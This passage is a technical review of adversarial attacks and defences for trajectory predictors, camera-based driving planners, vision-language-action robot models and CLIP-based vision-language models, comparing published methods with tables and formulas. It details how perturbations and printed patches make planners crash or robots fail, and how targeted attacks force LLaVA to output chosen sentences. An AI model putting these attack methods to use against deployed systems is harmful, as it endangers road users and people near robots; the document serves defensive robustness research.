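Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean data more in *AdvDO* than in RobustTraj. AgentFormer's miss rate on clean data rose from 28.2% to 35.1% in *AdvDO*, while with RobustTraj it was between 29% and 31%, compared with 29% for ordinary training. This is consistent with RobustTraj's additions protecting clean accuracy, but the two studies trained against different attacks, and the penalty is only one of the additions.

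Another result in *AdvDO* suggests that the 3% loss of clean accuracy in RobustTraj is an underestimate. When Cao and colleagues added bicycle-model trajectories to ordinary training, AgentFormer's clean ADE fell from 1.83 to 1.69 metres. RobustTraj also trains on extra data of this kind, but the ordinary model in its comparison apparently does not. Measured against 1.69 metres, RobustTraj's 1.91 would be a loss of 13%. This is a rough estimate because the ordinary models in the two studies differ slightly. A fair comparison would give both models the extra trajectories.

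### Collisions in simulation

Cao and colleagues tested whether better forecasts prevent accidents by connecting AgentFormer to a planner. The planner samples possible paths along the road and chooses the car's movements with model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of future motion. The attacker could shift positions by up to 1 metre and tried to mislead a series of consecutive forecasts. The self-driving car collided in ten cases with the ordinary model and avoided all ten collisions with the RobustTraj model. In one scene shown in the paper, augmentation combined with smoothing failed to prevent the crash.

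Even if the ten cases were a random sample of the scenes in which the ordinary model crashes, zero collisions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 26%. Cao and colleagues don't give the number of scenes they tried. They may also have picked the ten because the ordinary model crashed in them, in which case the count would leave out any scene where only the robust model crashes. They write that the method also reduces off-road driving, but their planner results count only collisions. The test compares the complete method with ordinary training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

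*AdvDO* gives fuller counts for undefended models. It tested two planners in 150 scenes, once with a single six-second plan and once with replanning every half second. The planner based on model predictive control collided 10 times and left the road 43 times with a single plan; with replanning, these counts fell to 7 and 23. A simpler rule-based planner always kept to the middle of its lane and never left the road, but it collided 26 times with a single plan and 12 times with replanning because it could not swerve. Cao and colleagues give no counts for the same scenes without an attack, so some of these accidents may have other causes.

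They also weighted each forecast error by how strongly it would affect the car's plan. The *AdvDO* attack raised AgentFormer's weighted ADE by 49% and its unweighted ADE by 85%. Much of the added error therefore concerned vehicles or movements that mattered little to the self-driving car.

In both studies, the other vehicles replay their recorded paths and do not react. In one *AdvDO* scene, a wrong forecast makes the self-driving car stop, and the vehicle behind runs into it. A real driver might have braked in time. Replayed traffic can therefore exaggerate the number of collisions, but it also leaves out accidents that begin with another driver's reaction.

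### Later comparisons

*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested several of the same defences with a different model and different data. It used the encoder of LaneGCN, a network that represents the road as a graph of lanes, and allowed the attacker to shift positions by up to 1 metre. It cites RobustTraj but did not test it.

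Their own method, SSAT, also constrains the features during adversarial training, but according to what they represent. It adds a network after the encoder that splits the features into three parts: one that should match the time gap to the vehicle in front, one that should indicate whether the car is going straight, left or right, and a remainder that follows a Gaussian distribution. When labels for the gap or the direction are available, training pushes the attacked features towards the values for the clean scene. RobustTraj's penalty needs no labels, but it treats every part of the features alike.

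The table gives the ADE in metres, under an attack that maximises it and on clean data:

| Defence | Argoverse 1, attacked / clean | Argoverse 2, attacked / clean | ApolloScape, attacked / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 / 1.43 | 4.52 / 0.79 | 3.93 / 1.78 |
| Smoothing at test time | 4.32 / 1.68 | 3.51 / 1.23 | 3.49 / 2.07 |
| Random changes to training inputs | 4.62 / 1.54 | 3.52 / 0.97 | 3.84 / 2.01 |
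| Generated training inputs | 4.53 / 2.50 | 4.43 / 1.99 | 3.53 / 2.24 |
| Standard adversarial training | 3.79 / 1.67 | 3.67 / 1.06 | 3.68 / 1.87 |
| SSAT | 3.51 / 1.75 | 2.67 / 1.20 | 2.90 / 1.87 |

Jiao and colleagues' results for augmentation are more mixed than their conclusion that it offers very limited improvement. Under this attack, random changes to the inputs beat standard adversarial training on Argoverse 2, and generated inputs beat it on ApolloScape. Against sideways attacks on ApolloScape, generated inputs reduced the error from 1.54 to 0.54 metres, while standard adversarial training reduced it to 1.15. Clean accuracy with generated inputs was poor, especially on Argoverse 2, where the clean ADE more than doubled.

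Jiao and colleagues report that SSAT lowered errors under attack by 32% to 73%. The upper figure is correct, but the lower one should be 26%, because the error on ApolloScape fell from 3.93 to 2.90 metres. SSAT also raised the ADE on clean scenes by 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2. Training on a mix of clean and attacked scenes reduced this increase but made the model somewhat less robust.

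Jiao and colleagues also list TRADES, a popular defence for image classifiers, among the methods that are inapplicable to trajectories or perform poorly, but they report no test results for it. TRADES penalises the difference between a classifier's output probabilities for the clean and the attacked image, and a trajectory has no classes to assign probabilities to. This rules out only the original version, because the penalty on forecast distance described in the mathematical analysis would be an equivalent for trajectories.

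Their results suggest that the choice of training attack matters a great deal. They trained models with standard adversarial training on three different attacks and tested each model against the attack that maximises ADE. On Argoverse 1, errors ranged from 3.33 to 4.28 metres. Surprisingly, the model trained on attacks along the road had the lowest error, while the model trained on the test attack itself had an error of 3.76. Replacing standard adversarial training with SSAT, with the same training attack, reduced the error by 0.05 to 0.52 metres. SSAT also kept much of its benefit without labels. After training on the ADE attack, the error under attacks along the road was 2.66 metres for standard adversarial training, 1.49 for SSAT without labels and 1.45 for the full method.

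The choice of model can matter even more than the defence. *STEP* attacked undefended predictors by altering the controls of a car at roundabouts. With shifts of up to 1 metre, attacks aimed at each model raised ADAPT's error from 1.74 to 2.32 metres, Wayformer's from 1.36 to 10.23 and AutoBot's from 1.65 to 14.49. AutoBot's error was close to 14.5 metres even when the bound was 0.25 metres or the attack targeted another model. AutoBot may therefore have reacted to something all the altered histories shared, such as the smoothing that keeps them drivable, rather than to a carefully chosen perturbation.

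## Attack tests: is feature distance the right quantity to control?

The feature-distance penalty makes most sense if the most damaging perturbations also move the context features furthest. One can test this by attacking the features directly and measuring how much the output degrades. In the tests so far, such attacks do less harm than the best attacks on the output, and they do no harm to one driving planner.

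### RobustTraj's context and latent attacks

The context attack of Cao and colleagues maximises the same feature distance that the penalty reduces. The latent attack looks for the perturbation that most changes the distribution of codes,

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z \mid X, Y)\,\big\|\, q(Z \mid X+\delta, Y)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the extra network that takes the true future as input during training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

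Cao and colleagues explain that the feature and latent attacks do less damage than the deterministic attack because each exploits only part of the model. Features and codes also have no true values, so these attacks can only maximise change, which doesn't always increase error. If the clean forecast is 2 metres too far left, a perturbation that shifts it 2 metres right removes the error, however far the features have moved. When the model forecasts, it draws its codes from the prior and no longer uses $q$, so the latent attack's disturbance of $q$ does harm only if it also disturbs something the forecast uses.

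The context attack does better as a source of training examples. These are the results for mini-AgentFormer without the penalty, in metres, with the deterministic attack as the test:

| Attack used in training | Clean ADE (0.5 m / 1 m) | Robust ADE, 0.5 m | Robust ADE, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context attack | 2.47 / 2.59 | 3.94 | 4.78 |
| Latent attack | 2.55 / 2.70 | 4.10 | 4.71 |
| Deterministic attack | 2.61 / 2.55 | 3.88 | 4.35 |

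Training on the context attack achieves 98% of the improvement over ordinary training that the deterministic attack gives at 0.5 metres, and 94% at 1 metre. Training on the latent attack, which has a different target, achieves 93% and 95%. These similar results again suggest that removing the random codes matters more than the choice of target, so the context attack's result is weaker evidence than it first appears that feature-moving perturbations and harmful ones overlap.

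These runs used the context attack to choose inputs for the prediction loss. Cao and colleagues did not compute the penalty at the context attack's perturbation, which would directly test whether the largest feature change is the one to suppress.

### Four driving planners

Bouzidi and colleagues compared attack objectives on DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS, the camera-based planners from the mathematical analysis. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates the planned path and scores it. The score is zero if the car is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, comfort, driving direction and time to collision. The attacker could change each colour value in the front camera's image by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range.

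The encoder attack maximises both the distance and the angle between clean and attacked image features. Two other attacks maximise the planner's training loss; one of them, DP-Attacker, does so at randomly chosen denoising steps. Bouzidi and colleagues' own attack, DERAIL, rewards unsafe behaviour in the planned path: driving straight ahead fast, drifting sideways and braking suddenly. The table shows how much of its clean score each planner lost.

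| Attack objective | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder features | −0.12% | 20.4% | 23.1% | 19.1% |
| Training loss | 15.9% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 16.8% |
| Training loss, random steps (DP-Attacker) | 34.2% | 24.3% | 44.7% | 16.4% |
| Unsafe behaviour (DERAIL) | 60.0% | 80.1% | 72.9% | 39.8% |

DiffusionDrive's overall score rose very slightly under the encoder attack, though it fell in 44% of scenarios. One would expect this from a harmless change, since a patch of random texture lowered the same planner's score in 45% of scenarios in a separate test.

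The encoder attack was not the weakest on GTRS-Dense, where it did more damage than either attack on the training loss. The collision rate fell from 7.9% to 5.7%, but the share of scenarios in which the vehicle left the road rose from 1.0% to 10.0%, almost as high as the 10.5% under DERAIL. Moving the features can therefore do harm, but the attacker can't choose which kind.

### Direction and decision margin

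These planners drive the candidate path with the highest score, so Bouzidi and colleagues argue that general corruption of the features may not raise an unsafe candidate's score above the safe one's. They think the gap between these scores in DiffusionDrive was large enough to keep the safe candidate on top.

Suppose there are two features, and staying in the lane scores $0.3 - 2c$ more than swerving, where $c$ is the change in the first feature. An attack that moves only the second feature by 5 leaves this gap at 0.3, so the car stays in its lane. Moving the first feature by 0.2, a change 25 times smaller, reduces the gap to −0.1, and the car swerves.

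Two of their measurements support the idea that direction matters. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare each attack's gradient at the image with the gradient of a separate collision loss. On two recorded drives, DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50, while DP-Attacker averaged −0.02 and −0.07. When they removed the sideways-drift term from DERAIL, DiffusionDrive's off-road rate fell from 40.5% to 3.8%, but its collision rate fell only from 63.3% to 46.8%.

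However, they did not measure the alignment of the encoder attack, which is the one that matters here. They also do not report how far any attack moved the features, or the score margins of the four planners, so it is unclear whether the encoder attack moved DiffusionDrive's features a long way in a harmless direction or hardly moved them at all. The second is plausible because feature distance is at its minimum on the clean image, so a search that starts there gets no useful gradient. Bouzidi and colleagues start DERAIL from the clean image and do not specify a starting point for the encoder attack. The encoder attack clearly made progress on the three GTRS planners, so a bad starting point could explain at most the DiffusionDrive result.

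The layer the features come from may matter too. The encoder attack targets the output of the image network, but the scoring head reads a bird's-eye-view map computed from that output. Later layers can discard part of the change before it reaches the scores.

Limiting feature change can still help, because DERAIL also has to act through the features, and a tight enough limit in every direction would stop it. But the results weaken the case for penalising the largest feature change, since much of the regularisation could act on directions that the decoder ignores. RobustTraj computes its penalty where the forecast error is largest, which looks like the better choice on this evidence. This still relies on the attacker having the same objective as the training attack. A driver trying to provoke a false lane change may use a direction that error maximisation seldom finds.

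### Robot policies: preserving the features weakens the attack

In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) limit how far an attack may move the features of models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their attacker places a printed patch in the scene. In one attack, UADA, the attacker designs the patch to push the predicted action as far as possible from the correct one.

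Wang and colleagues added a term to this objective that penalises the squared Euclidean distance between clean and attacked features in the image regions showing the robot. The term is much like the feature-distance penalty, except that here the attacker has to keep the distance small. With a low weight on the term, the patch distorted the robot's features and usually made the robot fail. As the weight rose, the features stayed closer to their clean values and the attack's success fell to about the level of a patch of random noise. They conclude that disrupting the robot's features contributes substantially to the attack.

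That conclusion seems plausible, but a heavily weighted extra term would weaken almost any attack, because the search then puts less weight on changing the action. A useful control would protect the features of an equally large part of the background instead. If that weakened the attack just as much, the robot's features would matter no more than the background's. The test also covers only one model, OpenVLA, and one set of simulated tasks.

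This is also somewhat at odds with another of their findings. Without the extra term, UADA changes features mainly at the patch, where it creates features resembling a second robot. Preserving the real robot's features should therefore barely weaken the attack. Either small changes at the real robot matter a lot, or the extra term overwhelmed the original objective.

Their defence gives somewhat stronger evidence that the damage passes through particular features. It uses the joint sensors to work out where the arm should appear in the image. If the visual features place the robot somewhere else, the defence masks the regions outside the arm that contribute most to the mismatch. On the same tasks, UADA reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 78% to 0%. Keeping the model from using the features of those regions brought it back to 69%, with the patch still in view.

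A trajectory or action can change only if the features change, at least in a model whose decoder sees the input through nothing else. How large the change must be depends on the decoder. For a small change $\Delta C$ and a fixed code, the output moves by approximately

$$\Delta \hat{Y} \approx J\,\Delta C,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of the decoder's slopes with respect to the features. A large $\Delta C$ does nothing if $J$ maps it to zero, and a small one can be serious if $J$ stretches it. This reconciles the robot result with the planners. The robot attack apparently needed to disturb features that the policy relies on, while DiffusionDrive may have tolerated a disturbance to features that had little influence on its choice. Wang and colleagues also concede that an attack on a particular task could distort how the model sees an object and leave the robot's features intact, so preserving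 one group of features doesn't guarantee safety.

The robot patches can change a limited area of the image by any amount, and a low Lipschitz constant gives little protection against perturbations this large. Just inserting a natural-looking picture of a second arm reduced OpenVLA's success from 78% to 6%.

### The precedent of adversarial logit pairing

If harm depends on $J\,\Delta C$, one could penalise the change in the output instead, but a precedent from image classifiers suggests caution. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added a penalty to adversarial training on the distance between a classifier's logits, the raw class scores it converts into probabilities, for a clean image and its attacked copy. The paper reported that ImageNet accuracy under PGD rose from 1.5%, the previous best, to 27.9%.

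Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested a classifier trained this way in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They kept the same limit on the perturbation but searched for longer, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. They also found that the training could make the loss around an image bumpier, which hinders a short gradient search.

A matching loss can thus fall either because the network has become stable or because the search has become worse at finding the perturbations to which it is unstable. Training doesn't distinguish between the two, because the loss is computed only on the perturbations that the search returns. The feature-distance penalty has the same weakness, and RobustTraj's training search takes just two steps. A test of RobustTraj's robustness therefore has to rule out a weakened search as the explanation, although this doesn't show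 that the robustness is illusory.

### Checks that a feature penalty needs

The test attack should target the final output. The penalty trains a model to keep the feature distance small, so a context attack's failure against that model is little evidence that its forecasts are robust. Cao and colleagues' deterministic attack does target the output. However, it maximises the error of a single forecast made from the average code, while their robust ADE is computed from the best of five random samples.

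A useful second attack would average the gradient over many random codes. In the earlier example of a forecast $h + 2z$ with $h = 0.5$, the slope of the squared error has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. A single code gives the right sign about 60% of the time, but averaging over 100 codes raises this to more than 99%, so an attacker can use more samples instead of removing the randomness altogether.

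The number of attack steps also matters. Against GTRS-Aug, DERAIL caused collisions in 32% of scenarios after 5 steps and 61% after 50. The rate at 20 steps was still about ten percentage points below the rate at 50, although Bouzidi and colleagues describe the gains beyond 20 as diminishing. The 20-step test of RobustTraj needs to be checked for convergence too, because an attack that converges in 20 steps on an ordinary model may not do so on a defended one.

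A search can also converge to a poor perturbation. Suppose an attacker may shift the car sideways by up to 0.5 metres either way, and a feature stays constant until the shift exceeds 0.3 metres to the left, then jumps. The slope is zero at 0.1 metres, so a search that starts there never moves. A random start has a 20% chance of landing beyond the jump, so twenty restarts find it with a probability of about 99%. But if all eight coordinates of a four-position history had to shift by more than 0.3 metres in a given direction at once, a random start would succeed about 2.6 times in a million, so restarts cannot replace a different kind of search.

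Results from Bouzidi and colleagues hint at this problem. They compared perturbations tailored to each image with a common perturbation applied to every image. On GTRS-DP, the tailored perturbations lowered the score by 73.8% and the common one by 75.6%. The tailored search therefore missed a more damaging option, since it could have used the common perturbation on every image. The difference is small, and the search may still have done well by its own objective, because DERAIL maximises a stand-in for the score.

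*DTP-Attack* (2026) searches without gradients for the smallest change to a car's history that makes the forecast fail. A forecast fails if its error exceeds a set threshold or if it shifts towards a chosen false manoeuvre. The search uses only whether each attempt succeeded, so flat or bumpy gradients cannot affect it. In tests on models including Trajectron++ and GRIP++, the attack produced false manoeuvres in 41% to 81% of cases, with perturbations below 0.45 metres, and raised forecast errors by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2.

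Those models had no feature penalty. Running the same attack on AgentFormer with and without one would show whether the penalty increases the size of the smallest harmful perturbation. The random codes would have to stay fixed during each search, since otherwise the same history could produce a failure on one draw and not on the next. A search that finds no harmful perturbation would still not prove robustness, because this method can also miss the smallest one.

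Cao and colleagues describe neither restarts nor a gradient-free attack. Another check that takes little compute is to keep the trained model fixed and raise the test bound well beyond 1 metre. The error should eventually become very large, because no forecaster can recover a path from positions that the attacker can move almost anywhere. If the error levels off early, the attack's search has probably stalled. The published figures for 0.5 and 1 metre cannot be used for this check because they come from models trained separately for each bound.

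### Which altered histories are realistic?

A stronger search is useful only if the histories it finds could occur. *DTP-Attack* imposes no explicit limits on speed or steering and relies on closeness to the recorded path to keep its trajectories realistic. Closeness helps but isn't enough. Suppose the attacker shifts three successive positions by 0.45 metres to the left, right and left, half a second apart. Following them would add a sideways acceleration of about

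$$\frac{4 \times 0.45}{0.5^2} = 7.2 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

which is near the limit of what an ordinary car can do. With shifts of 1 metre, the figure is 16 m/s², well beyond it. A smooth drift of the same size would need far less. The perturbation bound alone cannot distinguish these cases.

Most of the attacks in the driving studies change the past but keep the recorded future, and the two may not fit together even if a car could drive the altered past. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models via Future State Perturbation* (2025) argues that changing only the past can produce unrealistic scenarios and also miss weaknesses. Its attack changes both the past and the future of the hostile car, within limits on the car's dynamics, and preserves its overall manoeuvre. The forecast is then scored against the altered future.

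The difference affects what counts as an error. If a car really drives 1 metre further left throughout, a perfect forecast also lies 1 metre further left, but it has an ADE of 1 metre when scored against the old recording. Changes in speed have larger effects. In the two-position example used to explain the penalty, the attack made a car travelling at 12 metres per second appear to travel at 10. The forecast should ignore this change if a sensor fault caused it. But if the car really has slowed down and keeps its new speed, a forecast that ignores the change is 12 metres too far ahead after six seconds.

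The feature-distance penalty pulls the two histories' features together whether or not they lead to the same future. This is reasonable for measurement errors and for small deviations that the driver soon corrects, but the decoder needs some feature distance when the speed or direction really changes. A penalty based on realistic perturbations would therefore apply only to pairs of histories with the same future. Attacks that also change the future would test whether the model still responds when the futures differ.

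## Robot policies: fine-tuning image encoders to match clean features

For robots that act on camera images, retraining only the image encoder can restore much of the performance lost to an adversarial patch. So far, this has worked mainly against patches like those used in training. None of the robot studies below tested faint perturbations spread over the whole image, which are closer to what a Lipschitz constant describes.

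A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines the output as an action chunk, a list of upcoming movements. The robot may carry out only the first few before it takes a new image. A VLA model is therefore a conditional trajectory model, conditioned on the image and instruction. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) divides a VLA model into a vision encoder, a projector that converts image features to the language model's format, the language model itself and an action head. Here the vision encoder and projector together correspond to $f$, and the rest is the decoder.

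Altering a driving history may also change the correct forecast. Patches avoid this difficulty. A sticker on the table doesn't move the bowl the robot should pick up, so the correct movement is the same for the clean and patched images, unless the sticker hides the bowl.

### Training an encoder on changing patches

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, begin with an attack on the features, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). The encoder cuts the image into $N$ tiles and computes an embedding, a list of numbers, for each. Let $p_i$ and $p'_i$ be the embeddings of tile $i$ in the clean and patched images, and $w_j$ the embedding of word $j$ of the $M$ words in the instruction. EDPA looks for a single patch that works on many images by maximising two losses together. A contrastive loss, with weight 0.8,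 grows as each clean tile becomes less similar to its own patched version than to the patched versions of other tiles. An alignment loss, with weight 0.2, measures how much the patch changes the similarity between tiles and words:

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p'_i, w_j)\big|.$$

The search doesn't use the language model's weights or the robot's actions, so it resembles RobustTraj's context attack, except that it uses angles instead of distances. The patch is 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the 224 by 224 image.

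The defence trains the encoder while the patch keeps changing:

1. Keep a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original encoder, and start with a patch $\delta$ of random pixels.
2. Take a batch of robot images $v$ and improve the patch by one step of the attack.
3. Paste the patch into the images, written $v \oplus \delta$, and update the encoder to reduce

$$\tfrac12\,\|f(v) - f_0(v)\|^2 + \tfrac12\,\|f(v\oplus\delta) - f_0(v)\|^2.$$

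4. Every 1,000 steps, discard the patch and start again from random pixels.

The left-hand term keeps the features of clean images at their original values, and the right-hand term moves the features of patched images to those same values. Without the resets, the encoder would be trained on one slowly changing pattern and might learn to ignore only that pattern. A thousand steps are enough for each new patch to change substantially, because a pixel can go from black to white in 128 steps of 2/255. However, Xu and colleagues optimised their attack patches for up to 50,000 steps, so the patches in training may have been weaker than those in the tests.

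They tested the defence on OpenVLA, a VLA model with one camera, in the simulated LIBERO benchmark, which has four suites of ten tasks. Each result averages three rounds of 500 runs. The table gives success rates in per cent, before and after retraining the encoder. UADA, described in the previous section, and UPA are earlier attacks from *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025). Both target the robot's actions, and UPA specifically targets the direction in which the arm moves.

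| Patch in view | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 → 82.1 | 88.0 → 82.7 | 73.1 → 77.2 | 51.9 → 51.0 | 74.7 → 73.3 |
| Random noise | 65.2 → 80.6 | 60.8 → 84.0 | 62.1 → 77.0 | 25.1 → 49.8 | 53.3 → 72.9 |
| EDPA | 0 → 60.6 | 0 → 41.4 | 0 → 26.1 | 0 → 8.8 | 0 → 34.2 |
| UADA | 1.1 → 34.6 | 7.5 → 41.2 | 1.4 → 8.4 | 0.4 → 2.6 | 2.6 → 21.7 |
| UPA | 0.9 → 53.4 | 7.9 → 56.1 | 1.1 → 31.7 | 0.4 → 13.3 | 2.6 → 38.6 |

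With a noise patch in view, the retrained model did almost as well as on clean images, so the encoder had learned to ignore irrelevant squares. Against EDPA, it regained a little under half of its clean success on average, and hardly any on the Long suite, where a small error has more steps to spoil the task. Success on clean images fell by only 1.5 percentage points on average, but it fell by 5.3 on Object and rose by 4.1 on Goal.

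After retraining, UADA did more damage than EDPA on average, and UPA did slightly less. UADA and UPA both target the output, so only the UADA result fits the earlier finding that attacks on the output do more harm than attacks on the features. The comparison is also not quite fair, because the encoder had trained on EDPA patches but not on UADA or UPA patches.

### How the fixed target differs from RobustTraj's penalty

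The two terms contain a version of the feature-distance penalty. Expanding the squares shows that the loss equals

$$\Big\|\tfrac{f(v)+f(v\oplus\delta)}{2} - f_0(v)\Big\|^2 + \tfrac14\,\|f(v\oplus\delta) - f(v)\|^2.$$

The right-hand term is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ squared, with weight ¼. The left-hand term penalises drift of the midpoint between the two sets of features from the original features. For example, if a feature was originally 10 and the retrained encoder gives 9 for the clean image and 7 for the patched one, the loss is $\frac12(1 + 9) = 5$. Of this, 4 comes from the midpoint's drift to 8 and 1 from the gap between 9 and 7.

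The drift term fixes the scale of the features, so the encoder can't lower this loss just by shrinking them, as it can with RobustTraj's penalty. The decoder is frozen, so it couldn't undo the shrinking anyway. Features that ignore the image also have a high loss, because $f_0(v)$ differs from scene to scene. RobustTraj has to rely on its prediction losses to prevent features that ignore the input.

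The fixed target has drawbacks too. Xu and colleagues' loss doesn't include robot actions, so it penalises an error in a feature that steers the gripper no more than an equal error in one that the decoder ignores. The encoder also inherits any flaws in the original features. If the patch covers an important object, the loss trains the encoder to reproduce features of an object that isn't visible in the image. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such cases could harm the encoder.

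Robustness to this patch also differs from robustness to small perturbations. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a patch of this size can change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to about 87, while changing every colour value by 4/255 gives a distance of about 6. Small feature changes under patches therefore imply nothing about the encoder's response to small perturbations.

Training an encoder to resist patches can even make its features more sensitive to small pixel changes. Suppose the encoder learns to blank out any tile whose contrast exceeds a threshold. Strong patches then have no effect on the features, but a tiny change in the pixels of a tile just below the threshold makes that tile disappear. The training loss would be low even though the local Lipschitz constant near the threshold would be very large.

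### An earlier version for small perturbations

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, had a similar defence before robots did, and it was designed for small perturbations. Many of these models use the image encoder of CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained this encoder, $\varphi$, with a method they call FARE. For each image $x$, it minimises

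$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\varphi(z) - \varphi_0(x)\|^2,$$

where $\varphi_0$ is the original encoder and PGD searches for the maximum in ten steps. The search maximises feature distance, unlike the one behind RobustTraj's penalty.

FARE needs no separate term for clean images, because $z = x$ is one of the permitted choices. If the true maximum distance for an image is $m$, the fine-tuned encoder's features for the clean image and every permitted perturbed copy lie within $m$ of the original encoder's clean features. By the triangle inequality, no permitted perturbation can move the fine-tuned encoder's features more than $2m$ from their clean value. PGD gives only a lower bound on $m$, so a low training loss doesn't prove that $m$ is small.

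An older method, TeCoA, trained the CLIP encoder to classify labelled photographs by the angle between image and text embeddings. This angle doesn't depend on an embedding's length, so Schlarmann and colleagues point out that training could change the length arbitrarily. Language models attached to CLIP use the embeddings without normalising them, so such changes can disrupt these models. FARE prevents this by training the encoder to minimise the Euclidean distance to the original features, and a user can swap in the new encoder without retraining the language model.

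The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5, one of these vision-language models. The scores are averages over two captioning and two question-answering datasets, and higher is better.

| Encoder (bound used in training) | Clean | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE (4/255) | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

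FARE beat TeCoA on both clean and attacked images when both were trained against perturbations of up to 4/255. FARE's training took two passes through ImageNet without labels, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Even so, an attack at 4/255 cut the more robust FARE model's score by well over half.

The same model looks far safer when the attacker must make it output a particular sentence. In 150 attempts at 4/255, with six target sentences and 25 images, the attack always succeeded with the original encoder and never with this FARE encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the attack for 10,000 steps because it had been much less successful with 500. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since combined FARE and TeCoA, and reports better results than either alone.

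### A patch that captures the model's attention

Xu and colleagues' defence fails almost completely against a patch designed around a different weakness. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack called AGSD, which optimises the patch to draw attention from the action tokens, the elements of the model's sequence from which it computes the movement. Two further terms disturb the image features and their match with the instruction, much as in EDPA. OpenVLA with Xu and colleagues' defence failed in 96.6% of LIBERO runs on average under AGSD.

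Zhang, Yin and colleagues conclude that stabilising a model's attention is far more effective than aligning its features. This overstates the difference, because everything after the encoder stays frozen. If the encoder gave a patched image exactly the same features as the clean image, the attention and movement would also be the same. AGSD must therefore produce feature changes that the retrained encoder fails to remove. The plain squared distance doesn't give these changes extra weight, even though the decoder is very sensitive to them.

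Zhang, Yin and colleagues' own defence, SARF, does give them extra weight. It also retrains only the encoder, but matches three things to the original model's response on clean images: the direction of each tile's features, the attention that the action tokens give to each tile, and the similarities between tiles that matter for the instruction. Average failure under AGSD fell to 28.6%, even when they re-optimised the patches for the defended model. On clean images, failure rose only from 23.2% to 23.5%.

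Removing SARF's attention term raised failure under AGSD on the Spatial suite from 17.0% to 87.5%. This supports weighting feature changes by their effect on the output, though it isn't a direct test of Xu and colleagues' loss, because SARF's feature term compares only angles. SARF also resisted patches from other teams, with average failure of 26.8% under UADA, 26.0% under UPA and 27.4% under EDPA. But its designers describe re-optimising only their own attack, AGSD, against the defended model, so SARF still needs testing against attacks that other teams adapt to it.

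### Moving a defence from one task to another

OpenVLA has a separately trained model for each LIBERO suite, so the encoder defence would normally need a new training run for each. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, from an overlapping team, asked whether the weight changes learned on some tasks could protect a model for another. For source task $i$, they subtract the encoder's original weights from its defended weights:

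$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{R} - \theta_i.$$

They then add this update to the target model's encoder and leave the rest of the model unchanged. This requires encoders with the same architecture and initial weights, so that each number in the update applies to the corresponding weight.

Averaging several updates makes them shorter wherever they disagree. The updates from Spatial and Object were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.094. Their average had a length of 7.84, while the two updates had a mean length of 10.60. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore keep the direction of the average $\bar\Delta$ and restore the length:

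$$\Delta_{\text{SN}} = \frac{r}{\|\bar\Delta\|}\,\bar\Delta,$$

where $r$ is the mean length of the source updates. Here this multiplies the average by about 1.35.

The tests of this used Goal and Long, with OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that adds a wrist camera. With EDPA patches in both camera views, the undefended models succeeded in 22.2% of runs on Goal and 10.0% on Long. Adding the Spatial update alone raised this to 87.2% and 68.6%. The plain average did worse, at 76.6% and 62.0%, and the lengthened average did best, at 95.4% and 79.4%. Longer updates aren't always better, since doubling the average reduced success under attack to 74.2% and 54.4%. It also lowered clean success, for example to 76.8% on Long, compared with 92.4% for the lengthened average.

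The next table gives success rates in per cent for all three models in the study. Each rate is based on 500 runs. The third model, π0, generates movements by gradually transforming random noise, much as a diffusion decoder does. The last column shows the results of Xu and colleagues' defence when its training includes the target suite.

| Model and suite | Clean, before → after | EDPA, before → after | EDPA, trained on target |
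|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2 → 74.4 | 0 → 59.2 | 60.4 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8 → 52.2 | 0 → 27.4 | 27.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2 → 97.2 | 22.2 → 95.4 | 96.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2 → 92.4 | 10.0 → 79.4 | 85.2 |
| π0, Goal | 93.8 → 92.8 | 49.6 → 89.8 | 89.4 |
| π0, Long | 81.0 → 75.8 | 32.8 → 71.4 | 72.6 |

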